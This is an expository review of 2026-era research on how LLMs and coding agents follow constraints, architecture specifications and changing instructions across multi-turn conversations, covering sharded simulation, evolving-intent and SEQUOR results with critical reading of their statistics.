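Other tests have used newer models, though on different tasks. In *ANCHOR* (2026), agents work in existing repositories under engineering constraints. Claude Opus 4.8 completed nearly as many tasks with the constraints (43.6%) as without them (45.3%), but it failed at least one item on the compliance checklist in 81% of tasks. The checklist is strict, however, and includes instructions that other instructions override. The results were similar for software repairs in *SWE-Gate* (2026), where GPT-5.5 produced 227 repairs that passed the functional tests, but only 160 of them also passed the constraint tests.

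These newer agents wrote working code that broke the rules, which is nearly the reverse of what Dente and colleagues found. Their agents followed the rules but wrote code that didn't work. The kind of rule may explain some of the difference. "Use PostgreSQL" is easy to remember but hard to carry out, while a project's own conventions may be easy to follow but also easy to overlook. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) scores working code and rule-following separately, with one rate for passing the tests and others for how often a patch satisfies or violates design rules drawn from the developers' own discussions.

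Models also differ in how many rules they can follow at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models and fitted a formula to the average rate at which they satisfied each of k simultaneous constraints:

rate(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

With four constraints, the rate is about 56%. The loss per added constraint ranged from 2% for Claude 4.7 to 28% for a DeepSeek model. If coding agents vary this much, an average such as 30 points is a poor predictor for any one of them.

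### Whether architecture specifications help

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) argues that prompts should include the architecture, in a format chosen to suit the model. A reader of *Constraint decay* might instead conclude that it is better to leave the architecture out.

Canedo designed a task-management service with 25 routes and seven components. Five of the components are services that must communicate through a shared event bus instead of calling one another directly. Canedo described this architecture in five formats with the same content. One was plain prose, another combined diagrams with numbered constraints, and a third added an OpenAPI specification. The other two were C4, an architecture-modelling notation, and TypeScript interfaces, which declare in code what each component accepts and returns. Six models each built the service three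 times from every format, for 90 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results from 1 to 10.

The format made almost no difference when Sonnet 4.6 was also the builder, with averages between 8.33 and 8.50. It mattered more for most of the weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 5.58 from prose and 7.25 from the OpenAPI version. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the routes from prose and 100% from TypeScript interfaces. Canedo concludes that structured specifications narrow the gap between strong and weak models.

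The evidence for this is thin because there are only three trials per combination and no significance tests, and GPT-5 was slightly more sensitive to format than the weaker GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash's jump from 33% to 100% with the TypeScript version may also mean only that three trials succeeded instead of one. Every route-coverage figure for the two Gemini models is 33%, 67% or 100%, which is what three trials would give if each scored either 0% or 100%.

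A smaller comparison bears more directly on constraint decay. In three trials, Canedo gave Sonnet 4.6 the same features and routes but no architecture. The average grade was 5.08, compared with 8.42 with the prose specification. This difference overstates the benefit of specifying the architecture, because the grade is the mean of four ratings and two of them measure how well the code matches an architecture that the agent had never seen. Those two ratings account for 2.42 of the 3.34 points between the grades. The rating for code quality is more informative. It was 7.33 without the architecture and 9.00 with it, although the same model wrote and graded the code. Sonnet 4.6 implemented every route with or without the architecture.

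The two studies don't really conflict. Canedo calls them complementary, because Dente and colleagues vary the number of constraints and Canedo varies their format. Dente and colleagues mainly measured whether the service works, while Canedo mainly measured whether it has the intended structure. An architecture rule can improve the structure while making bugs more likely.

The two studies come closest to disagreeing about the effect of an architecture rule. Agents in *Constraint decay* lost 9.1 points when required to use clean architecture, while Sonnet 4.6 lost no route coverage in Canedo's study. But a route counts as covered if the program contains code to handle it, whether or not that code works. Canedo's service also stores everything in memory, so it involves none of the database work on which agents lost the most in *Constraint decay*.

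*CodeSpec* (2026) provides better evidence that specifications can help agents write working software. Its method turns an architecture specification into programs that check the code while the agent is still writing it. Canedo reports that agents passed 71.8% of complex tasks with these executable specifications and 43.8% with textual ones. The benefit may come as much from the repeated feedback as from the architecture.

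Outside such experiments, developers usually give architectural guidance in context files, most commonly *CLAUDE.md* and *AGENTS.md*, which an agent reads at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions in these files, and explored and tested more thoroughly as a result, but didn't perform significantly better. Other studies that Ghimire and Damian review had mixed results. One found that context files reduced running time, and another found that an architecture document made the code conform better to the intended design.

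The guidance can also be wrong. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules from context files, such as "never import server code into the client", against the projects' code. In 33 cases (18%), the code already broke the rule when it was written, and nearly all of those rules stayed broken. An agent in such a project reads a rule that the surrounding code contradicts. The agents that built Conduit did not face this conflict because they started from an empty directory.

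## The same task revealed piece by piece

The agents that built Conduit had every rule before they wrote any code. Laban and colleagues tested how models perform when the user reveals a task over several messages. The 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 39% lower on average than when they received the same task all at once.

These models weren't working as agents, because they wrote one text reply per turn and had no tools. Only the conversation carried over from one turn to the next, so they never had to deal with broken files or crashed servers left by earlier turns.

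### Cutting an instruction into shards

The method, sharded simulation, cuts an instruction from a single-round benchmark into shards, short messages that each contain one piece of information. The snowball problem described earlier becomes five shards: the question, the fight with Jay's sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and the melting. The answer is five hours with all five shards and three hours without the last one.

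Laban and colleagues made about 600 sharded instructions this way. A language model first marked the pieces of information in each original instruction, and instructions with fewer than three were discarded. The model then rewrote each piece as a shard, something a user might type. The overall goal always comes first, and the other shards have to make sense in any order. To check that no information had been lost, the researchers had a model attempt the original, a bulleted list of the shards, and a shuffled list ten times each. They kept the instruction only if the model scored at least 80% as well on both lists as on the original. Two of the researchers then read every remaining instruction and edited it where necessary. Only 45 of HumanEval's 164 problems were kept, because most were too simple to split.

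The instructions cover six tasks. Four are graded as right or wrong: writing a Python function (Code), writing a database query (Database), writing calls to other programs (Actions) and solving school arithmetic problems (Math). The other two, captioning a table (Data-to-text) and summarizing about twenty documents with citations (Summary), are scored from 0 to 100.

### One conversation, step by step

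The simulated user opens with the first shard, and the model can reply in any form, without being told that more information is coming. A classifier sorts the reply into one of seven types, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt. If the reply is an answer attempt, another component extracts the answer, for instance a number or a block of code, and a program scores it. A correct answer ends the conversation. Otherwise the user reveals at most one more shard, and the cycle repeats until the shards run out.

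GPT-4o-mini plays the user in four of the tasks. It has instructions to be lazy and brief, ask no questions, and answer "I don't know" or something similar when the model asks about anything the shards don't cover. The caption and summary tasks don't need a simulated user, because the model must produce an updated answer at every turn.

Suppose the melting comes last in the snowball conversation, after the model has answered "three hours". The model could redo the calculation and get five hours, but it could also repeat "three hours" or try to adjust that answer. For example, it might add the time needed to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours. At 20 an hour, that takes 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2. This is still wrong, because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

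In one conversation that Laban and colleagues print in full, the user asks Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invents four pastries, including a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and keeps adjusting them as the user describes what Andrew actually baked. It correctly works out 40,000 calories for the cinnamon rolls and 45,000 for the blueberry muffins in separate turns, but it never adds them up, so its final answer is 45,000 instead of 85,000.

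The scoring favors the sharded conversations. Each conversation receives the score of its best attempt, so a model with five shards gets up to five tries, while a model with the full instruction gets one. Even a lucky early guess counts as a success. This makes the drop in scores more convincing, since the scoring rule should have raised the sharded scores.

### Results on the six tasks

Laban and colleagues compared three conditions. FULL gives the model the original instruction in one message. SHARDED is the conversation described above. CONCAT puts all the shards in one message as a bulleted list. If cutting and rewording the instructions had damaged them, scores would fall in CONCAT too.

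They ran each model ten times on each instruction in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the average score across models for each task. The Summary row excludes two models because the documents were too long for them.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
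| Math | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Data-to-text | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summary | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Scores were lower under SHARDED than under FULL in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command-A on captions, which scored 0.2 points higher under SHARDED.

CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so rewording explains little of the overall drop. Some of this agreement comes from the selection process, which had already removed instructions that scored poorly as lists. In Code, rewording accounts for 6.5 of the 21.5 points lost, mostly because weaker models had trouble with the bulleted version. In Math, it accounts for about one of the 27 points lost.

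Models that did well on the full instruction lost about as much as the others. The average relative drop ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to almost 50% for OLMo-2-13B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, lost 35.5%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a long chain of thought before they reply, lost 36% and 39%.

On Actions, the older Llama 3.3-70B oddly fell less than two newer models. Its score dropped from 95.0 to 71.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 95.4 to 33.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3. The scoring may be partly responsible. One instruction asks for a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, and the model has to write both calls in a single answer. A model that had already written the Taylor Swift call might reasonably add only the Maroon 5 one. That would be right in a working system where the first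 call had already run, but here it counts as a failure.

### 39%, 35% and 25 points

People cite three different figures for the drop. The main one, 39%, is a relative drop. Laban and colleagues divided the SHARDED score by the FULL score for each model and task, and these ratios average 61%. This method gives a lot of weight to small changes in low scores. Llama-3.1-8B's fall from 7.6 to 3.4 on summaries counted as a 55% drop, while GPT-4o's fall from 88.4 to 61.3 on Code counted as 31%.

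The 25-point drop is the difference between the average scores in the paper's introduction, 90% for single-turn tasks and 65% for sharded ones, which would be a relative drop of only 28%. These averages are hard to match to the detailed results. The six rows of the table average about 66 for FULL and 39 for SHARDED. The difference is similar, at 26 points, but the FULL average is much lower than 90%, which is closer to what good models score on the right-or-wrong tasks.

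The 35% seems to be an older version of the 39%. It appears in a figure caption in the 2025 preprint by Laban and colleagues, but the preprint's abstract and the caption in the 2026 conference version both say 39%.

### Aptitude and unreliability

An average of 60 could mean that a model always solves 60% of the problems, or that it solves every problem 60% of the time. To tell these apart, Laban and colleagues calculated three numbers from the scores S₁, …, S_N of N runs on the same instruction:

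P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

P is average performance. A, which they call aptitude, is the model's performance on a good run. U, unreliability, is the difference in performance between a good run and a bad one. They then averaged each number over all the instructions.

They illustrate this with ten instructions, each run ten times. With the full instructions, a model always solves nine and always fails the tenth, so P = 90, A = 90 and U = 0. In sharded conversations, P falls to 60. The model may now always solve six and always fail four, which gives A = 60 and U = 0. It has then lost aptitude but is as predictable as before. Or it may solve nine of the instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and never solve the tenth. A is then still 90, because each of the nine has good runs, but U is also 90.

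The actual results were closer to the second possibility. Average aptitude fell by 16% from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to 50. The 90th percentile score fell by about 12 points, and the 10th percentile score fell by 38, from 53 to 15. In FULL, the stronger models were also more reliable, but in SHARDED every model had an unreliability between 44 and 63.

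These percentages need careful reading because four of the six tasks allow only scores of 0 and 100. If a model solves such an instruction in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A fall from eight successes to two would change neither number, although the model had become far worse. A small loss of aptitude therefore means that most problems still had a few successful runs, but the models may have been much less likely to succeed. Average performance is a better measure of that likelihood.

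### Two messages are enough

A user who reveals one fact at a time is a little unnatural, and Laban and colleagues admit that this could look adversarial. They therefore split each of 31 instructions into versions with one to eight shards, keeping the total information the same, and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on every version.

Much of the decline in performance occurred when the task was first split, from one message into two. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49, and its aptitude fell from 100 to 87. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability rose from 32 to 45, and its aptitude fell from 90 to 68.

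Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of shards makes no major difference once there are two. This fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability stayed between 45 and 65, better than GPT-4o, whose unreliability kept climbing and reached 71 with eight shards. The instructions in this experiment were also unusually complicated, since they all came from originals with eight shards, while a typical one has three to five. Withholding half of such an instruction may still leave out a lot, and withholding one detail from a simple request could have a smaller effect.

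### Repeating the instructions and lowering the temperature

Two further conditions test a simple explanation, that the models forget what the user told them or fail to put it together because it is scattered. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier shards with each new one, so the model never has to look back. In RECAP, the conversation runs as in SHARDED, but in a final message the user says the earlier answers were wrong, lists all the shards again and asks for another try. Laban and colleagues ran both conditions with two models on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

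| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Repetition helped, so forgetting or scattered information probably causes some of the failures. SNOWBALL closed 31% of the gap between SHARDED and FULL for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. RECAP closed about half, but it is hard to use because a program can't predict which message will be the user's last.

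GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, even though RECAP's final message contains all the information that CONCAT contains. The most likely reason is that the model could still see the earlier conversation, including the wrong answers, and this hurt its performance. Some of the gap may instead come from wording, because the recap repeats the simulated user's phrasing of the shards, which may be worse than the edited originals.

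Laban and colleagues also told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification. Its average over the same four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. GPT-4o gained about 7 points on Code and lost 6 on Actions.

Randomness is another possible cause of the unreliability. A model chooses each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always picks the word it gives the highest probability, although small hardware differences can still change the result. If randomness were the only cause, lowering the temperature should remove most of the unreliability.

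Lowering the temperature made both models more reliable when they had full instructions. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 at the usual temperature of 1 to 2.8 at zero, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 16.0 to 6.8. In sharded conversations, lowering only the model's temperature reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 41.0 to 31.8 but left GPT-4o-mini's at about 50. When the simulated user's temperature was also zero, both models were at about 30. This is an improvement, but both were still far less reliable than with one complete message, and the user's temperature can't be lowered when the user is a real person. Even at zero, one different token early on can change the rest of the conversation.

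### Four behaviours

Laban and colleagues went through the conversations for reasons and found four patterns.

The models answer too early. In Code and Math, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and it may keep those guesses after the real details arrive, as with Andrew's tiramisu strip. But part of the difference may come from how the turns were counted. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the researchers counted only the turns that took place, every correct first attempt falls in the last fifth. In the other four tasks, the models nearly always answered at once, so there were too few late first attempts for a comparison.

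The models also build on their old answers instead of replacing them. Their answers grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20–300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even correct programs were 27% longer, at 850 characters compared with 668. Laban and colleagues call this answer bloat. It would matter more for a coding agent, which has to work with the extra code in later rounds.

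When writing summaries, the models neglect the middle of the conversation. The user supplies new documents at each turn, so the citations show which turns the model drew on. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn, 13% to documents from the first, and only 8% each to documents from the second and third. An even split would be about 12% per turn.

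Finally, the models write too much. Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same instruction and found that runs with shorter replies usually did better. In Database, the runs with the shortest replies averaged 43.8 and those with the longest averaged 31.3. The opposite was true in Actions, where the shortest averaged 41.5 and the longest 50.8. Long replies may contain more assumptions, which the model can later mistake for something the user said. This could also explain why the reasoning models, whose replies were a third longer, did no better than the rest.

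All four patterns are correlations. For example, a model might write long replies because it has misunderstood the task, and making it write less wouldn't necessarily help. A 2026 reply names a different cause in its title, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*.

### Simulated users and newer models

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversations. It covers only English text and tasks with checkable answers, so its results may not apply to creative writing. The simulated user always states the goal in the first message and has usually supplied every detail by the end. Real people may leave something out, misunderstand the model or give up, so Laban and colleagues think the real problem is probably worse than their results suggest.

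That isn't certain, partly because the simulated user almost never tells the model what it got wrong. A person who saw an imaginary tiramisu strip in the answer would probably object, and the model might then correct it. People can also give more than one detail at a time. In an earlier study that Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to relay a complete question through a chat window gave all of it 34% of the time.

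The models are now old, so the exact numbers are best treated as historical. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) named the study one of two outstanding papers at a major machine-learning conference. They discussed its "dated models" but judged that the method and conclusions still applied to current ones.

Later tests at least partly support them. Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because The Decoder describes the 33% figure as a comparison with CONCAT, and the older models' drop measured that way was roughly 36%.

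*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports the same effect in five small open models, which lost at least 31% before special training closed most of the gap. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides code for running the test on other models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses almost the same simulated user to study models that answer from retrieved documents.

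In all of these sharded conversations, the user only adds information. Jay wants 60 snowballs throughout, and "three hours" was never the right answer. Tack and colleagues added revisions and switches, so an answer could be right at one turn and wrong at the next.

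## Revised details, switched tasks and replaced rules

When a user corrects a detail or changes the task, an agent has to drop what the user said that no longer applies and keep the rest. Tack and colleagues tested nine models in seven-turn conversations with such changes. All nine were newer than the 15 models in the original sharded simulations. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school arithmetic and from 86% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, though the second drop is too small to mean much on its own.

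### What the user wants, in symbols

Tack and colleagues describe what the user wants at turn t as an intent state:

Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Rₜ, yₜ)

The function f is the task, such as finding a restaurant. C is the set of arguments, or details, that define the task. R contains the arguments the user has revealed so far, and y is the correct answer. If a user wants a vegan restaurant in New York but has mentioned only the city, C contains both details and R contains only New York. The agent sees the messages and has to infer the rest.

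The three kinds of change affect different parts of this state:

- Reveal: fₜ = fₜ₋₁, Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁ ⊆ Rₜ
- Revision: fₜ = fₜ₋₁, |Rₜ| = |Rₜ₋₁|, Cₜ ≠ Cₜ₋₁
- Switch: fₜ ≠ fₜ₋₁, Cₜ ∩ Cₜ₋₁ ≠ ∅

In a reveal, only R grows, so the correct answer stays the same even if the agent's best guess changes. In a revision, R has the same number of details as before, but at least one has a new value. In a switch, f changes, and the details that carry over are those in C both before and after the switch.

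### Writing the conversation backwards

Each conversation has to end on a problem from a single-round benchmark so that the original verifier still applies. Tack and colleagues therefore choose the problem first and then invent the earlier turns that lead up to it.

In the snowball problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 8 an hour to melting and needs five hours to have 60. To include a task switch, the conversation needs an earlier task about the same situation, such as finding how many snowballs Jay will have after two hours. To also include a revision, it needs a false value that the user later corrects, such as 30 snowballs an hour instead of 20.

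The user starts by asking how many snowballs Jay will have after two hours if he makes 30 an hour, and the agent should answer 60. The user then adds that 8 melt each hour, which lowers the answer to 44. Next, the user asks how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs, and the answer is about 2.7 hours. The user then says, "Wait, I need to correct that," and says Jay makes only 20 an hour. The task and all its details now match the original problem, and the verifier checks for an answer of five hours.

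Each mistake here gives a different wrong answer. An agent that misses the revision will answer 2.7 hours, and one that forgets the melting after the switch will answer 3 hours. An agent still working on the first task will answer 24 snowballs.

In the test, GPT 5.1 split each problem into a task and its details, then invented the false values and earlier tasks. A scheduler ordered the changes so that the user gave every detail of one task before switching to another, and stated a false value before correcting it. A script then turned each change into a message with a stock phrase such as "I forgot to mention."

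GPT 5.1 also checked the results and discarded a problem if the extracted pieces no longer led to the original answer or if the details of an invented task changed that answer. A false value had to change only one detail in a sentence, because otherwise the later correction might not undo every change.

### Scores on four benchmarks

The main test uses two changes of each kind, for up to seven turns including the first. It covers 200 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 100 questions from BIRD-SQL that the model answers by writing a database query, 100 research questions from BrowseComp+ that require searching documents, and 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage correct when the model receives the original task in one message and the percentage correct at the end of the conversation.

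| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
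| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The GSM8K results are the clearest because every model lost between 16 and 22 points, far more than the standard error of about 3 points for a score near 80% on 200 problems. Stronger models did not lose less, and GPT 5.5 lost slightly more than GPT 5.1.

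Most scores on BIRD-SQL and BrowseComp+ have standard errors of 4 or 5 points, so chance could explain Gemini's 3-point loss on BIRD-SQL. It is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's losses of more than 20 points on both benchmarks.

With 50 tasks, a SWE-bench score near 86% has a standard error of about 5 points. GPT 5.5's fall to 80% is a difference of three tasks, and Gemini's is a difference of one. Memorization may also hide some of the damage on SWE-bench, because an agent that recognizes the original issue at the last turn may not need the earlier conversation.

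### Three scores of zero

GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 solved more than half of the SWE-bench tasks from one message but solved no tasks over seven turns. Gradual confusion is unlikely to be the cause, because even an agent with a 10% chance of solving each task would fail all 50 in only about one of every 200 runs.

Tack and colleagues blame the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They report that several agents, such as GPT 5.1, used up their calls or ran out of time. Fewer than 4 calls in 100 ran code or applied edits, and the rest searched or read files. They don't name the others, but Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 are the obvious candidates.

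The models also had different call limits. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 often ran out of calls too, so Tack and colleagues gave them 200 per turn. DeepSeek then scored 76% in both conditions. GPT 5.1 might well have scored above zero with the same limit.

GPT 5.1 still solved 50% of the tasks when the conversation contained only reveals and 62% when it contained only revisions, but it scored zero whenever there were switches. In a switch, the agent must do a different software task before it reaches the one that is scored. The scaffold sends the next message when the agent submits its work, so an agent that keeps exploring during an early task may never reach the final one. The zeros are real failures, but including them in an average would be a mistake because they are weak evidence of whether the agent understood what the user wanted.

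### Which changes cost the most

To separate the kinds of change, Tack and colleagues ran GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 on conversations that contained only some of them. GPT 5.5's scores are below, and each kind listed occurred twice.

| Changes | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
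| Switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Revisions and switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Switches lowered scores the most on GSM8K and BIRD-SQL, by 11.5 and 15 points, while reveals and revisions lowered them by only 2 to 4. Tack and colleagues overstate their results when they call switching consistently the most challenging change, because on BrowseComp+ GPT 5.5 lost 19 points from reveals and 3 from switches. A research question with missing clues has many possible answers, so the agent may have settled on a wrong one early. But that wouldn't explain why it did better with all three kinds of change than with reveals alone.

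Adding more kinds of change doesn't always lower the score, either. On BIRD-SQL, GPT 5.5 improved from 65% to 71% as revisions and then reveals were added to the switches. On SWE-bench, it scored higher with revisions than with no changes, but the difference was two tasks and could easily be chance. The extra turns may also have helped, because they allowed up to 300 tool calls instead of 100.

The results with reveals suggest that rewording is not the main cause of the drop on GSM8K. Tack and colleagues have no equivalent of the CONCAT condition in sharded simulation, but their conversations with reveals use the same kind of rewording, and GPT 5.5 lost only 3 points in them. Rewording could account for more of the loss on BrowseComp+, where a language model also rephrased the messages to sound more natural.

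To test whether length alone makes conversations harder, Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.1 four-turn GSM8K conversations with one change of each kind, then lengthened them to seven turns by repeating messages. The repetition did not lower the model's score, which was 87.0% on the short version and 87.5% on the long one. When the seven turns contained two changes of each kind, the model scored 82.0%. This 5-point loss is weak evidence that the extra changes hurt, because it is only about 1.5 times its standard error if the two samples are independent.

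Models did fairly well when the final question came immediately after a switch, but substantially worse when a reveal or revision came in between. In the second case, the agent has to combine details from before and after the switch.

### Losing track of the task

An agent may give a wrong answer because it misunderstood what the user wanted, or because it understood and still failed. Tack and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by asking GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after every turn of a GSM8K conversation. A second model compared each statement with the user's actual intent.

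GPT 5.1's tracking score was 98% in conversations with two reveals, 96% with two revisions, 89% with one switch and 82% with two switches. Misunderstanding the task is therefore a plausible cause of many of the failures after switches. GPT 5.1 solved 87% of the problems with two switches, which is higher than its tracking score, but the tracking score covers every turn and the accuracy score covers only the last.

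Two experiments with GPT 5.5 on BIRD-SQL tested whether a reminder would help. In the prompt recap, each message after the first ends with a request to list the conditions that still apply before answering, so the model has to find them itself. In the oracle recap, the simulator supplies the current task and every detail that still applies. For example, when a user says they want a count instead of a list, the recap adds that the question is about customers who are female, were born before 1950 and live in the Sokolov district.

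Both recaps helped. In the conversations with only switches, the oracle recap raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the original question was given in one message. Taken at face value, two thirds of the loss came from the model failing to work out what the user wanted. The other 5 points might come from old queries and outdated details distracting the model, as a similar gap did for GPT-4o in the sharded tests, but 5 points is only slightly more than one standard error. The oracle recap is useful only for diagnosis, because in real use no program knows the user's true intent.

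Reasoning didn't help GPT 5.1 on GSM8K conversations, where it scored 82.0% with reasoning and 83.0% without it. Withholding BIRD-SQL's expert-knowledge hints made the problems harder and lowered GPT 5.5's score by 3.6% when it had the question in one message and by 9.0% when the user's intent evolved. Training on conversations with evolving intent looks more promising. After fewer than 50 training steps, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 64% to 76% on evolving GSM8K conversations and did no worse on the original problems.

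These conversations are artificial in ways that could matter. Only the last answer counts, so an agent could get every earlier turn wrong and still pass. The scripted user also never objects to mistakes, though objecting doesn't always help. In one coding session that Baumann and colleagues describe, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections.

Many switches in the test are mild, so two in seven turns is less change than it may seem when compared with that study, where few users changed their goal. For example, asking for a count of customers after asking for a list is a switch under the formal definition, though most people would call it a follow-up question.

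### Fifty turns of rules

Repeating three messages did not hurt performance on GSM8K, but much longer conversations seem to make models worse at following rules about style and format. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, in which the models only write text and have no tools.

The rules come from real conversations with chatbots in 2023 and include "All responses must be snarky," "Don't use any pronouns" and "Write 2 paragraphs." A language model extracted them, and several filters reduced them to 1,446. Canaverde and colleagues kept a rule only if it suited most of 100 sample tasks, if models usually broke it when they hadn't been asked to follow it, and if three judge models usually agreed on whether a reply obeyed it.

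The user in each conversation is one of 200 invented people who asks questions about their day. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the model only has to remember the rules. The user gives those rules in one of five ways:

- Single: one rule at the start.
- Tuples: three rules at the start.
- Replace: one rule at a time, with a new one every 5 or 10 turns.
- Add: one rule at the start, then another every 5 or 10 turns until there are three.
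- Everything: a random mixture of additions and replacements.

When a rule changes, the user says so explicitly, for instance with "Forget all constraints provided earlier." The user never tells the model that it has broken a rule.

GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judges whether each reply follows each rule in force. A turn succeeds only if the reply follows all of them. The test covered ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table shows how many percentage points five of these models lost between the first turn and the fiftieth, along with the average for all eleven. Replace and Add are the versions with changes every 10 turns.

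| Model | Single | Tuples | Replace | Add | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Average of 11 models | 26.1 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 65.4 | 27.2 |

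The abstract of *SEQUOR* reports drops of more than 11%, 40% and 9%. These are close to the drops for Gemini, the best model overall, but the average drops are much larger.

The 65-point average loss under Add partly reflects a harder task, because the model must follow one rule at the first turn and three at the last. Tuples is a fairer comparison because it has three rules throughout. Once the third rule had arrived, average accuracy was lower under Add than under Tuples, so models did worse when the three rules arrived separately than when they arrived together.

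Replacing a rule brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, but accuracy then fell faster than it had at the start. The last rule in the Replace column appears at turn 41, so most of the average 22.7-point loss seems to have built up in nine turns. Under Single, the models lost 26.1 points over 49 turns.

Truncation may explain some of the decline. When a conversation grew too long for a model's context window, Canaverde and colleagues cut off the oldest part, which under Single and Tuples contains the rules. GPT-oss-120B wrote so much that its conversations under Single averaged 95,000 tokens, and most of the models have windows of 128,000 to 256,000. The rule may have been cut from some of its longest conversations. Truncation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-oss-120B lost even more accuracy under Everything, where the rules in force were never more than about 15 turns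 old.

The judge's errors make the scores too low. In a check on sample answers, it recognized 98.8% of violations but accepted only 88.3% of the answers written to obey a rule. If its errors were independent, a model that obeyed three rules perfectly would pass only about 69% of turns. But these errors lower scores throughout the conversation, so they probably account for little of the decline from the first turn to the last.

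### Rules that survive their withdrawal

The judge in *SEQUOR* checks only the rules in force. If the user replaces "Include rhymes" with "Write 2 paragraphs," a model can write two rhyming paragraphs and still pass. In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) calls the error of still following a replaced rule "residue" and that of breaking a rule that still applies "omission."

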